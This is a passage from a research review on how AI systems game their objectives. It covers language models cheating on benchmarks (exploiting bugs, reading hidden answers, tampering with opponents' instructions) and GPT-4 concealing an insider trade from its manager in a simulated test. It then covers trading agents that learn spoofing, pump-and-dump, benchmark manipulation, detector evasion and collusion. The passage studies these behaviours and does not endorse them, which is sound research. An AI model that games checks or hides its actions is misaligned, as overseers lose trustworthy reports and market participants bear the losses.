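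| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking an undesirable action that brings a high reward |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose instructions are missing |
| Programming (easy and hard versions) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong result |

Every leading model tested sometimes gamed the specification in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. Average rates were highest in the easy programming problems, the multiple-choice questions with an announced score, and the sales setting.

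The intended goal is debatable in some of these settings. A programmer who asks for code that passes the tests may want exactly that, even if one test is wrong. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that they may have missed ambiguities, but point out that most settings produced a low rate of specification gaming in at least one model.

The customer service and email measures also slightly overstate gaming on average, because each is a difference between two rates, with negative differences counted as zero. If a model withheld the link from 20 percent of customers regardless of their mood, chance alone would give it an average gaming rate of about 2 percent with 100 conversations of each kind. The sales setting has neither problem, because a model that records another employee's sale as its own has clearly not done what the company wanted.

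### Telling the model not to cheat

If models game specifications because they misread what people want, a clear instruction should stop them. Phan and colleagues added one of two reminders to their prompts and measured the average cheating score, in percent, across ten categories of task:

| Model | No reminder | "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
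| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 16 | 13 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | 22 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 80 | 59 |

The reminders' effect ranges from almost complete to slight, and Gemini's score rose slightly after the first reminder. Results vary as much in other tests. In METR's test of o3 on one research task, telling the model to avoid cheating or to solve the task as intended made almost no difference. Most of the 20 runs under each instruction still included a plan to cheat. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists and having real consequences, 14 of 20 runs included one.

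Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the specific exploit and told the model not to use it. Gaming fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in programming. Employers could rarely give such precise instructions, because they would have to foresee each exploit.

Some of the gaming happened because the instructions didn't cover tasks the model could not solve. When the data-entry prompt included an instruction to skip such tasks, the gaming rate dropped below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate was 7 percent. Models that had invented a summary of a missing article mostly stopped once they were allowed to leave the summary out.

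Wording also had a large effect in a chess test that Phan and colleagues repeated. A language model with access to tools could consult a chess engine that was available in the test environment. In the original prompt, the model was told that the test measured its ability to beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do by its own play. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to say that the test measured its ability against "other players". Use of the engine fell from 90 to 15 percent of games for GPT-6 Astra and from 30 percent to none for Claude Fable 5.1, with 20 games in each condition. Someone asked to do the impossible might reasonably conclude that outside help is allowed, so misunderstanding probably explains much of the engine use under the original prompt.

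The effect of a reminder is harder to interpret, because "Don't cheat!" may tell a model something it had not inferred or give more weight to something it already represented. Phan and colleagues add that an explicit ban hints that someone is checking, but they found no sign that suspecting a test made agents more honest. Agents cheated in 75 percent of the runs in which they voiced such a suspicion and in 62 percent of the others. If cheating continues after a reminder, ignorance was not the whole cause, but reminders cannot show how much of the original cheating was due to ignorance.

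### Harder tasks

A cleaner test changes a task's difficulty but not its rules. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5-Codex) text games and a small file system. They planted the solution in one file and a bug in the game's source code, and their software automatically recorded whether a model used either.

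In Wordle, the player finds a five-letter word from coloured clues, and the researchers made it harder by allowing fewer guesses. They added discs to the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. They shuffled the tiles more in a sliding-tile puzzle. Each game had five levels of difficulty, and each model had ten runs at each level.

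For most models and games, exploitation rose steadily with difficulty. At every difficulty level, the models had the same information about what was allowed, so a misunderstanding of the rules would not by itself produce this pattern. The difficulty level did change how much a model could expect to gain by playing honestly.

Mistakes could also explain the Tower of Hanoi result. The bug let a player put a larger disc on a smaller one, and a model that loses track of the discs may do this by accident. More discs mean more moves and more chances to make this mistake. The objection applies less to Wordle, because fewer guesses make the game shorter.

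Roth and colleagues made a wider comparison of 12 models on 21 games, and accidents may also have affected those results. Models exploited bugs in 35 percent of runs on average, read the hidden solution in 13 percent, read an opponent's private instructions in 18 percent and tampered with them in 4 percent. The small open model Gemma 4 31B triggered bugs in 36 percent of runs but never used the other three exploits. It also won the fewest games honestly, so clumsy play may explain its bug rate. Clumsy play does not explain why GLM-5.1 opened the opponent's instructions in 60 percent of runs.

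Roth and colleagues argue that the exploits were deliberate, partly because models repeated them. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games. They often needed several games to find the hidden answer, but after using it once they almost always used it again. This repetition rules out chance, but a model that thought it was allowed to read any file would do the same, and the standard prompt did not forbid reading files. Explicit rules help to separate the two explanations. Exploitation fell in all five models when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and fell further when it banned exploits, but it did not stop entirely.

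The researchers also varied the pressure to win. Some prompts promised rewards and punishments, and others threatened to replace the model if it lost. These prompts had little effect, though Claude and Gemini exploited the games slightly less under greater pressure.

### Whether stronger models game less

Two benchmarks have produced opposite results on this question. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues had agents write 30 programs, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined features that the specification already required. The models were GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and six cheaper or open models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. All eight passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models failed more of the hidden ones.

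In CHEATBENCH, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than their successors. On the four matched tasks, they found fewer of the planted clues and acted on a smaller share of those they found. But these are averages across tasks. Over all its runs, GPT-5 cheated in 5 percent of protein-design tasks and 95 percent of tasks that asked where a photograph was taken.

The two benchmarks count different things. SpecBench counts any shortfall on the hidden tests as reward hacking, whatever the cause. A typical failure was a database program that handled each type of query separately and could not combine them. It passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this failure as deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. A programmer with limited skill could produce the same result while trying to meet the specification.

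More tests helped in some cases. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, the gap grew by 25 points. The database agents seem to have needed the feedback from the extra tests, while the compiler agents were unable to satisfy all the tests at once.

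CHEATBENCH counts attempts to take a forbidden shortcut, and in many tasks it includes failed attempts. A more capable model could therefore have a smaller SpecBench gap, because its honest work is better, and a higher CHEATBENCH score, because it finds shortcuts more easily. Neither result supports the prediction that gaming disappears as models understand more.

Ability also predicts cheating poorly among current models. In the main CHEATBENCH comparison of nine agents, average cheating rates ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62 percent of the mathematics tasks but never in five of the other categories. Muse Spark 1.3's average rose from 42 to 97 percent when different software supplied its tools and instructions, although the model and its knowledge were the same.

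These percentages are weak evidence about behaviour in everyday use, because several CHEATBENCH tasks make honest success impossible. In one, the agent must count the pieces of a jigsaw by eye, but the checker rejects the true count and accepts only a planted number. The protein checker also accepts only planted sequences. Such tasks measure what an agent does after honest work has repeatedly failed.

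### When cheating spoils the measurement

Gaming can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs to do tasks of the length that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case, Sol extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer.

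METR normally counts an attempt that involves cheating as a failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but the interval widens to 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.

The first method can underrate a model that could have done the task honestly, and the second gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly from other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

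### A simulated insider trade

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research ran the best-known test of a language model in a trading role. They had GPT-4 play Alpha, a trading agent at an invented firm under pressure to perform. A colleague messaged Alpha about a merger before it became public. Buying shares on such a tip is insider trading, which is illegal. The model could trade and then had to report to its manager, Amy.

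*Artificial Insider*, a law journal note by Manabat, recounts that GPT-4 traded on the tip and then deceived its operators about it. Nobody had instructed the model to lie. However, the probability of the trade differed substantially between prompts that permitted it or stressed profit and prompts that strongly discouraged it.

The case looks like evidence that the model did not act out of ignorance, because a system that saw nothing wrong with the tip would have had no reason to hide it. Shkolnikov objects that the researchers staged the scene. He argues that the prompt supplied the role, the objective and the temptation, and the model continued the story to fit them. He compares the model to a person who reads out a misleading script, where the listener is deceived but the plan to deceive came from the script's writer.

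The objection weakens the claim that GPT-4 had deceptive aims of its own. It matters less to a firm that wants to use such a model, because the firm would also supply a role, a profit target and pressure to meet it. Shkolnikov accepts that the behaviour can do harm wherever the plan came from.

He also re-tested the concealment with two open models from 2026, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In his version the trade had already taken place, and he measured how strongly each model favoured a false "no" when asked whether it had received non-public information. The preference was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen when Amy did not already know about the tip than when she did. These differences depended heavily on the wording of the question. They averaged 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, and only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

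A narrow optimiser could not behave like this because it has no information about what a manager believes. Broad knowledge was necessary for this harm and did not prevent it.

Shkolnikov then tested whether the models were pursuing the objective in the prompt. Telling Alpha to maximise quarterly returns made concealment more likely when it protected the gains, by 12 points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen. The instruction also made concealment more likely when concealment would forfeit the gains, by 3 points in Gemma and 4 in Qwen, whereas a consistent profit-maximiser would have become more honest. The instruction may have worked partly by suggesting a character who cares about profit and hides things. This result is tentative because Shkolnikov's checks suggested that the models had not reliably understood which answer would be more profitable.

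In a further comparison, he gave the models an objective and a reason to conceal the tip, either alone or with an explicit plan to attribute the trade to public analysis. Adding the plan increased the preference for concealment by another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Giving the models a motive therefore had much less effect than giving them a plan for the deception. The re-test covers two fairly small models and does not measure how often newer models would make the trade, so it does not show whether the leading models of 2026 would repeat what GPT-4 did.

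### How far ignorance explains gaming

Comparing models before and after training on rewards provides evidence for the role of the objective. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of open models, including DeepSeek V3 and R1. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The second model gamed specifications more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

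This training rewards high scores and is unlikely to make a model forget what users want. But it also makes models more capable, and some of the untrained models could not get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat. The comparison therefore does not distinguish a stronger tendency to game the task from a greater ability to do so.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found slightly more gaming at high reasoning effort than at low effort in all six models they compared, though the margins of error overlapped in three. If gaming were a careless mistake, more reasoning should reduce it. But each model did game less with more reasoning in at least one setting, and the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with high effort.

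The word "objective" can mislead here, because a model under test usually receives no reward. METR notes that o3 is not rewarded for its scores in METR's evaluations, and interprets the cheating as a habit from training that carried over to similar tasks. If so, the original fault would be a training reward that did not distinguish cheating from honest work, and the habit would persist even when a new user gave sound instructions.

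A narrow optimiser can control a model with broad knowledge, as one SpecBench run shows. A search program repeatedly asked a coding agent for versions of a compiler and chose among them by their scores on the visible tests. One version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Another was a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 percent of those and none of the hidden ones. The search program selected the table because it used only the scores, so anything the coding agent could have said about the purpose of a compiler made no difference.

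Ignorance of the intended goal is enough to explain the boat's behaviour, and unclear instructions explain much of the gaming by some language models. Ignorance cannot explain why some models state a rule and then break it, or exploit a game more as honest play becomes less likely to succeed. The experiments do not measure how much each cause contributes, but together they show that a system's knowledge of the intended goal protects people only if something makes the system act on it. An execution algorithm that received data on other traders' losses would keep causing them unless its objective or limits took those losses into account.

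## Simulated markets with profit-seeking agents

In a real market, it is hard to find out which losses a particular trading program caused. Public order data are anonymous, so a researcher can't tell whether the trader who placed an order also cancelled it a second later. A live experiment would put other people's money at risk and might break the law if the program manipulated prices. Replaying old data is safe, but recorded prices don't respond to new orders, so the program can't harm anyone or learn that it could.

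Artificial markets avoid these problems. Researchers write software that keeps an order book, as an exchange does, and fill the market with simple programs that trade by fixed rules. They then add the program they want to study and give it an objective, usually profit. The other traders react to this program, and the researchers know who placed every order and can repeat the same day without it. But the researchers have to decide how the other traders behave, and the results depend on those decisions.

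### A program that learned to spoof

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, investigated whether a firm with honest intentions could produce a spoofing program by accident. His simulated stock market had 1,010 background traders:

- 500 "zero intelligence" traders placed random orders around a private estimate of what the stock was worth.
- 500 "value" traders compared the market price with a private estimate and traded on the difference.
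- 10 order-book traders, which were much faster, predicted short-term price moves from the orders in the book.

Byrd first wrote a spoofer by hand. It bought shares, placed large bids just below the best bid, and waited for other traders to push the price up in response to the apparent demand. It then sold its shares and cancelled the bids. This made money, so he knew spoofing could be profitable in his simulated market.

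He then replaced the spoofer with an agent trained by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much long-run reward each action brings in each situation. A few yes-or-no facts described each situation, such as whether the agent owned shares, had open orders, or could meet its profit target by selling now. The agent could take six actions: buy at once, place a bid slightly below the current price, sell everything, cancel its open orders, replace them with new ones, or do nothing. Its reward was the gain or loss on each completed trade, minus a small cost for every message to the exchange.

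None of these actions is improper by itself, and the reward had no term for spoofing. But training can combine the actions in small steps. Suppose the agent owns shares and places a large bid while exploring. The order-book traders take the bid as a sign of demand, the price rises, and the agent sells at a better price than usual. Q-learning then raises the estimated value of placing such a bid while owning shares. Cancelling the bid after the sale keeps the agent from buying shares at the price it has just inflated. The agent could mislead other traders without representing them or having any information about what they believed.

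To measure spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network to recognise it from sequences of 20 order messages. The network used only whether each message placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or to sell. It gave each sequence a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means spoofing. It misclassified 37 of about 520,000 sequences that were not used in training.

Byrd also trained a restricted agent that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing, and two "guided" agents that used the detector during training. The results below are daily averages in dollars. The last column covers nine of the ten order-book traders, because Byrd reports the one nearest the exchange separately.

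| Agent | Profit | Detector score | Result for each order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule, written by hand | 517 | 0.000 | −1,654 |
| Restricted learner | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 |
| Spoofing rule, written by hand | 48,627 | 0.842 | −158,853 |
| Unconstrained learner | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 |
| Learner guided through its reward | 19,987 | 0.072 | −86,130 |
| Learner guided through its choice of action | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 |

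The unconstrained agent earned about 150 times as much as the restricted one. It could have made an honest profit, as the restricted agent did, but spoofing earned more. The 61,764 figure is for bids of 2,500 shares, a size Byrd set. Other sizes earned between 23,644 and 120,997. The detector score of 0.755 is an average over all sizes, so the table does not give the score for the agent that earned 61,764.

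### Who lost the money

The figures for the different groups add up to almost exactly zero if they are averages per trader. On that reading, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day to false signals when the bids were for 2,500 shares. The agent gained less than 1 percent of this. Nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 slower traders, who gained between about $3,400 and $10,500 each. Byrd presumes that the order-book traders had been exploiting the slower ones and no longer could.

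Nobody chose that transfer, though someone who dislikes high-speed trading might welcome it. Nothing in the agent's objective kept the losses it caused in proportion to its own gain. With bids of 1,500 shares, the agent earned 120,997 and each order-book trader lost 546,697. With bids of 2,500, it earned about half as much, while their losses grew by 38 percent. The unconstrained agent also had rare but catastrophic losses of its own, which Byrd thinks occurred when somebody traded against its spoof bids.

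### Training against a detector

Byrd used the detector to guide training in two ways. In the first, he multiplied the reward for a profitable trade by one minus the detector score, so a gain of $1,000 after a sequence that scored 0.9 counted as $100. In the second, the agent used the detector to score each possible next action and scaled down that action's estimated value accordingly. The second method has a weakness when the estimated value is negative, because scaling a loss towards zero makes a suspicious action look better.

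Both guided agents earned about two thirds less than the unconstrained agent, and their detector scores fell by at least 90 percent. They also no longer suffered catastrophic losses. Byrd concludes that they stayed profitable without learning to spoof. However, he equates spoofing with a high detector score and acknowledges that guidance can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises.

His tables also support a less favourable reading. The guided agents earned about forty times as much as the honest rule, and the order-book traders still lost about $84,000 each, compared with less than $2,000 under the honest rule. The second guided agent's detector score was 95 percent lower than the hand-written spoofer's, but the order-book traders' losses were only 47 percent lower. This comparison is rough because the two may have used different order sizes.

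The gains and losses also resemble those seen with spoofing. With the honest rule, the order-book trader nearest the exchange gained about $2,000 a day and the value traders lost about $30 each. With either guided agent, as with the spoofers, that order-book trader lost money and the value traders gained.

The guided agents may have earned part of their extra profit innocently, from bids they were content to have filled. They could leave bids waiting in the order book, which neither the honest rule nor the restricted agent ever did. A large genuine bid can also mislead traders who read too much into the book. Byrd did not test an honest agent that placed waiting bids, so his figures don't show how much of the extra profit was innocent. One test would be to rerun the simulation with order-book traders that ignore the guided agent's bids. If most of its profit disappeared, that profit had come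 from misleading them.

Whichever explanation is right, the detector is a proxy. It learned to recognise sequences from one hand-written spoofer, and it ignores price and size, so it treats a bid for 2,500 shares the same as a bid for 25. Training an agent to earn as much as possible while keeping the detector's score low favours any profitable manipulation that the detector misses. Byrd cites a 2020 study by Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman in which a spoofing agent learned to escape detection by disguising its orders as ordinary market making. He recommends using several detectors together. That would leave fewer gaps, but a firm would still need to keep at least one detector out of training to check the result.

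### Moving the price by trading

A program can manipulate a market with real purchases and sales, as well as by spoofing, which depends on orders that never trade. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, let a program buy one share, sell one share or do nothing at each of 800 moments, and deliberately gave it no trading strategy. A genetic algorithm started with 10,000 random lists of 800 actions and scored each by the profit it made in a market with 900 background traders. It kept the best 400 lists, recombined and mutated them to replace others, and repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated runs.

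The winning list began with heavy buying, which pushed the price up. The background traders based their forecasts partly on recent price movements, so the price kept rising after the program had almost stopped buying. The program then sold its shares gradually at the higher prices. Traders call this scheme "pump and dump".

Mizuta also ran the search on a fixed series of prices that did not react to the program's trades, which is how firms usually backtest a strategy on historical data. In this test, the program bought shares while they were below their underlying value. It could not discover manipulation because its trades did not change the price.

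Backtesting therefore gives some protection, but it doesn't show what the program's own large orders would cost. A firm can correct this by building a simulator in which prices react to the program's orders, but the program may then learn to manipulate those prices.

Mizuta's result shows that a search can find manipulation, but not how easily. Every run used the same random numbers, so the search fitted 800 actions to a single market that always behaved the same way. The winning list of actions would be useless in any other market, and Mizuta ran the whole search only once. His background traders were also easy to exploit, because he drew the weight each gave to past price movements from a range 100 times as wide as the range for the weight on underlying value.

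Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, replaced the background traders with a formula for how trades move the price. In the formula, a larger trade moves the price more, but less than in proportion to its size, as many studies of real markets have found for individual trades. A trader can exploit this by buying in small pieces and selling in larger ones.

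For example, suppose a trade of *v* shares permanently moves the market price by √*v* cents, and the trader's own price is *v*/2 cents per share worse than the market price just before the trade. She buys nine shares one at a time, which raises the market price by 9 cents, and pays 40.5 cents more than the nine shares cost at the starting price. She then sells them three at a time. Each sale lowers the market price by only about 1.7 cents, so she receives 51.9 cents more than the shares cost at the starting price and makes a profit of 11.4 cents. If a trade's permanent effect on the price were proportional to its size, each sale would lower the price by 3 cents and she would break even.

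Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent without giving it the formula. They compared it with a conventional method that was given the formula's form and estimated only the coefficients, using the same amount of data. When prices fluctuated very little, the conventional method did better because its estimates were very accurate. When fluctuations were moderate, the learning agent did better and found profitable manipulation even from limited data. When fluctuations were large, neither could find the opportunity.

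This experiment is good evidence that a learning agent can discover manipulation without a model of the market, but weaker evidence that an agent would prefer manipulation to honest trading. The agent had to start and finish with no shares, and the price had no trend of its own, so on average it could make money only by moving the price. Byrd's agent, by contrast, had an honest way to earn a profit.

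### Testing the conditions on Nasdaq data

The artificial traders may not react as real ones do. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, addressed this by working out mathematically when spoofing is the best strategy and then checking those conditions on real order books. They studied a market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices (the spread). Its objective was profit minus a penalty for holding a large position, since the price might move against that position. As in Byrd's experiment, the program could take ordinary actions and was not instructed to spoof.

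In their model, Cartea and colleagues describe the state of the order book by its imbalance, which is the number of shares in the best bids minus the number in the best offers, divided by the total of both. If buyers bid for 600 shares and sellers offer 600, the imbalance is zero. An extra bid for 700 shares raises it to about 0.37, above the one-third threshold for a book they call "buy-heavy". The best queues for Apple shares in April 2023 averaged roughly 600 shares, so an order of this size would have been enough to make the book buy-heavy.

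Other traders behave differently when the order book is unbalanced. In Apple shares, orders to buy at the going price arrived almost nine times as often when the book was buy-heavy as when it was sell-heavy, although they were smaller on average. A market maker with shares to sell can therefore place a large bid, wait for the book to become buy-heavy, and then offer its shares when a buyer is more likely to arrive.

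Cartea and colleagues prove that spoofing is the best strategy for some range of penalties under two main conditions. An offer to sell must be more likely to fill than a bid when the book is buy-heavy, and less likely when it is sell-heavy. Both conditions held for all six large US stocks they examined, whether the program acted every five seconds, every second or every half-second.

Somebody may trade against the spoof order and leave the market maker with an even larger position. If the penalty for holding a large position is high enough, the best strategy no longer includes spoofing. A firm could therefore turn an honest program into a spoofing one by relaxing a risk limit that appears unrelated to manipulation. Better learning would not prevent this, because spoofing would then be the best way to meet the program's objective.

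The data do not show that real traders would be fooled by the false signal. An order book often becomes buy-heavy because traders have good news about a company, and the same news brings in more buyers. A spoof order creates the same imbalance without the news, so it may attract fewer buyers than imbalances did in the historical data, which would be a case of causal Goodhart.

Cartea and colleagues relaxed the assumption that a large order always tilts the book. For most of the stocks, their result still held if the order tilted the book 50 to 80 percent of the time, but for Cisco and Intel it had to do so 80 to 96 percent of the time. The check did not test how people respond to the state of the book.

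Their definition of spoofing is also broad. It covers any large order that the program follows with an order on the other side of the book, even if the market maker would be glad to trade on both. In their example for Amazon shares, spoofing was the best strategy only when the market maker preferred its large order to be filled. US commodities law defines spoofing by intent to cancel, so it might not cover such an order.

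### Losses outside the market

In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2022) simulated a market in which people who never trade can be harmed. A financial benchmark is a published price or rate, often calculated from trades, that other contracts use to determine payments. One trader, the manipulator, held outside contracts whose value depended on the benchmark, while the background traders had no stake in it. The manipulator used either simple hand-written strategies or strategies learned by deep reinforcement learning.

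Manipulation reduced the manipulator's gains from trading and the total gains of all the traders in the market. But the manipulator made so much more on its outside contracts that the traders' combined gains rose when those contracts were included. The extra money from the contracts came from the people on the other side of them.

Suppose a manipulator makes $10,000 on its contracts by moving the benchmark one cent, and the trades needed to move it reduce the traders' combined gains in the market by $3,000. The traders as a group, including the manipulator, are then $7,000 better off, while the people on the other side of the contracts lose $10,000. An observer who counted only the traders would report an improvement, although everyone together is $3,000 worse off. The observer could not infer the motive from the manipulator's trading record either, because it shows only that the manipulator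 made less money in the market than it could have.

### Learners that come to collude

So far, each market has had a single learning agent. When several learn at once, they can act like a cartel without being told to cooperate or having any way to communicate. Researchers first found this among pricing algorithms in simulated product markets. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied it in financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. According to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), they found that well-informed traders using reinforcement learning earned more than they would have under competition by reacting too little to their information.

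Traders can earn more by holding back because each trader's purchases raise the price for the others. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by $1. Each trader pays the final price for all its shares.

| | Shares bought by each | Rise in price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 3,333 | $6.67 | $11,111 |
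| Holding back | 2,500 | $5.00 | $12,500 |

When both traders hold back, they earn more and the price reflects less of what they know, so other investors make decisions using a less accurate price. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that the learned behaviour also reduced liquidity.

Each trader still has a reason to buy more. If one keeps to 2,500 shares and the other buys 3,750, the second earns about $14,063 and the first only $9,375. Dou, Goldstein and Ji identified two ways this restraint can last. In one, the programs learn to punish a trader that buys more by trading aggressively themselves. This happens only if prices are not too efficient and the traders' information advantage is not too great.

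The other mechanism, which the survey calls "artificial stupidity", is a shared bias in how the programs learn. For example, a program might lose money by trading aggressively on a few unlucky days and never try it again. If every firm's program learns this way, they all trade too cautiously, and the collusion doesn't depend on punishment. It can persist even in efficient markets. It is also an exception to the usual concern about optimisation pressure, since a better learner might discover that it could earn more by competing.

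According to the survey, a market can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are foolish, if their mistakes are independent and cancel out. But when many firms use programs that have learned from similar data or run on the same underlying model, those programs may all make the same mistake at once.

Learning agents can also coordinate their manipulation. Cartea and colleagues simulated pairs of market makers with different tolerances for risk and counted spoofing sequences over 50 time steps. In one set of runs, based on Cisco shares and half-second decisions, both market makers started with no shares. Trading alone, the more cautious one averaged 37 sequences and the more tolerant one averaged 10. When the two were trained separately and then put in the same market, each averaged 41. The more tolerant one had many more opportunities because it could exploit the imbalance that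 the cautious one had created.

Adding a second learner sometimes reduced spoofing. When both market makers started with the same positive number of shares and kept learning while they traded with each other, one stopped spoofing and the other averaged 15 sequences, compared with 10 and 40 when each traded alone. Cartea and colleagues warn that this kind of coordination makes manipulation harder to detect. One program can exploit a false signal that another created, so the whole sequence may not appear in either firm's records.

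Two recent papers, *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) and *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), study collusion between execution algorithms. It is less obvious here who is harmed. If two programs each have a large order to sell and race to finish first, both clients get poor prices. If the programs learn to sell slowly instead, the clients save money at the expense of buyers who would have got a bargain, and the price may fall less sharply. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) studies what agents built on language models learn from reinforcement learning in markets.

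### How much the researchers supplied

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled manipulation to find out what would deter it. The agent moved around a small grid whose squares represented levels of growth in an investment portfolio. An obstacle on one square represented a lack of liquidity. The agent could buy and sell honestly, or it could choose actions labelled as manipulative, which moved the obstacle out of its way. From one square, it could reach its target in two steps by spoofing or in four by trading honestly.

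When honest and manipulative trades each carried a 1-point penalty, spoofing was among the best actions in most squares. Raising the penalty for manipulation to 4.53 points, to represent a fine, eliminated it. Manipulation persisted even when it moved the obstacle only 10 percent of the time. In a separate simulation based on two US share indexes, the spoofing strategy made an average profit of 7.68 percent, compared with 6.85 percent for honest trading and 5.83 percent for buying and holding.

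These results do not show that manipulation can arise by itself, because the agent had manipulative actions to choose from and the model assumed that they worked. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also say that they chose grids in which manipulation could be the best strategy. The other studies supplied less, but each still contained something that made manipulation pay:

| Study | Actions available | Why manipulation paid |
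|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Honest trades and labelled manipulative ones | Manipulation moved an obstacle |
| Byrd | Buying, selling, bidding and cancelling | Ten traders relied on the order book |
| Mizuta | Buying or selling one share | Background traders followed trends |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | Buying or selling up to 15 units at a time | Small trades had disproportionate effects |
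| Cartea and colleagues | Small and large orders on either side | Orders arrived faster when the book tilted |

Together, the last four studies show that manipulation can be the highest-scoring policy when a program is rewarded only for profit, even if it can take only ordinary trading actions. The studies used different learning methods and market models, so the result does not depend on a quirk of one simulator. However, it requires a market with a weakness to exploit, and the researchers chose models that had one.

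### Real traders, surveillance and costs

Some of these weaknesses exist outside simulations. In a study cited by Cartea and colleagues, Eun Jung Lee, Kyong Shik Eom and Kyung Suh Park used Korea Exchange data that identified individual traders and found that spoofing brought substantial extra profits. It is still unknown whether a learning program would find such a strategy in a real market and be able to keep using it.

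Byrd's order-book traders lost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day but kept using the same rules. A real firm would probably rewrite its program or switch it off, which would remove the source of the spoofer's profit. Nine of the ten traders also lost money on average when nobody was spoofing, so firms like them might not survive in a real market. Byrd's agent also had a large speed advantage, because its messages reached the exchange in 33 billionths of a second, more than 600 times as fast as those of the quickest order-book trader.

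None of these profit-seeking agents faced a regulator that might investigate later. The fine in the 2015 model applied every time the agent manipulated the market, whereas real authorities catch only some offenders. If they caught one act in ten, the extra cost of 3.53 points would have to rise to about 35 points to have the same average effect. A fine also cannot influence what a program learns unless the firm includes it in the program's training, even though the people who run the firm may fear it.

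Learning in a live market is also expensive, because a program has to try many bad actions before it finds good ones. Cartea and colleagues therefore expect market makers to do most of their training offline, with at most some experimentation in the market. Mizuta's comparison suggests that the danger then depends on the training data. A program can learn that its orders move prices if it practises in a simulated market that reacts realistically, but not if it practises on fixed historical prices. The realistic simulator also gives the firm a chance to catch the manipulation before the program trades with real money, provided the firm records what happens to the other simulated traders as well as its own profit.

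## Official investigations of market failures

Regulators who investigate a failure in a real market can demand records of who traded with whom. But they cannot rerun the day without the program they suspect, so people can still dispute their conclusions about causes. The best-documented case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The SEC investigated it with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by staff of both agencies, describes what happened.

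### A sale of 75,000 contracts

The staff did not name the seller, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed it was Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas. The company feared that the Greek debt crisis would spread to the United States, and its managers "decided to reduce the funds' equity exposure quickly", according to a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. They kept the funds' shares and sold E-Mini futures, contracts each worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index. A seller gains when the index falls, which offsets losses on the shares. The order was for 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

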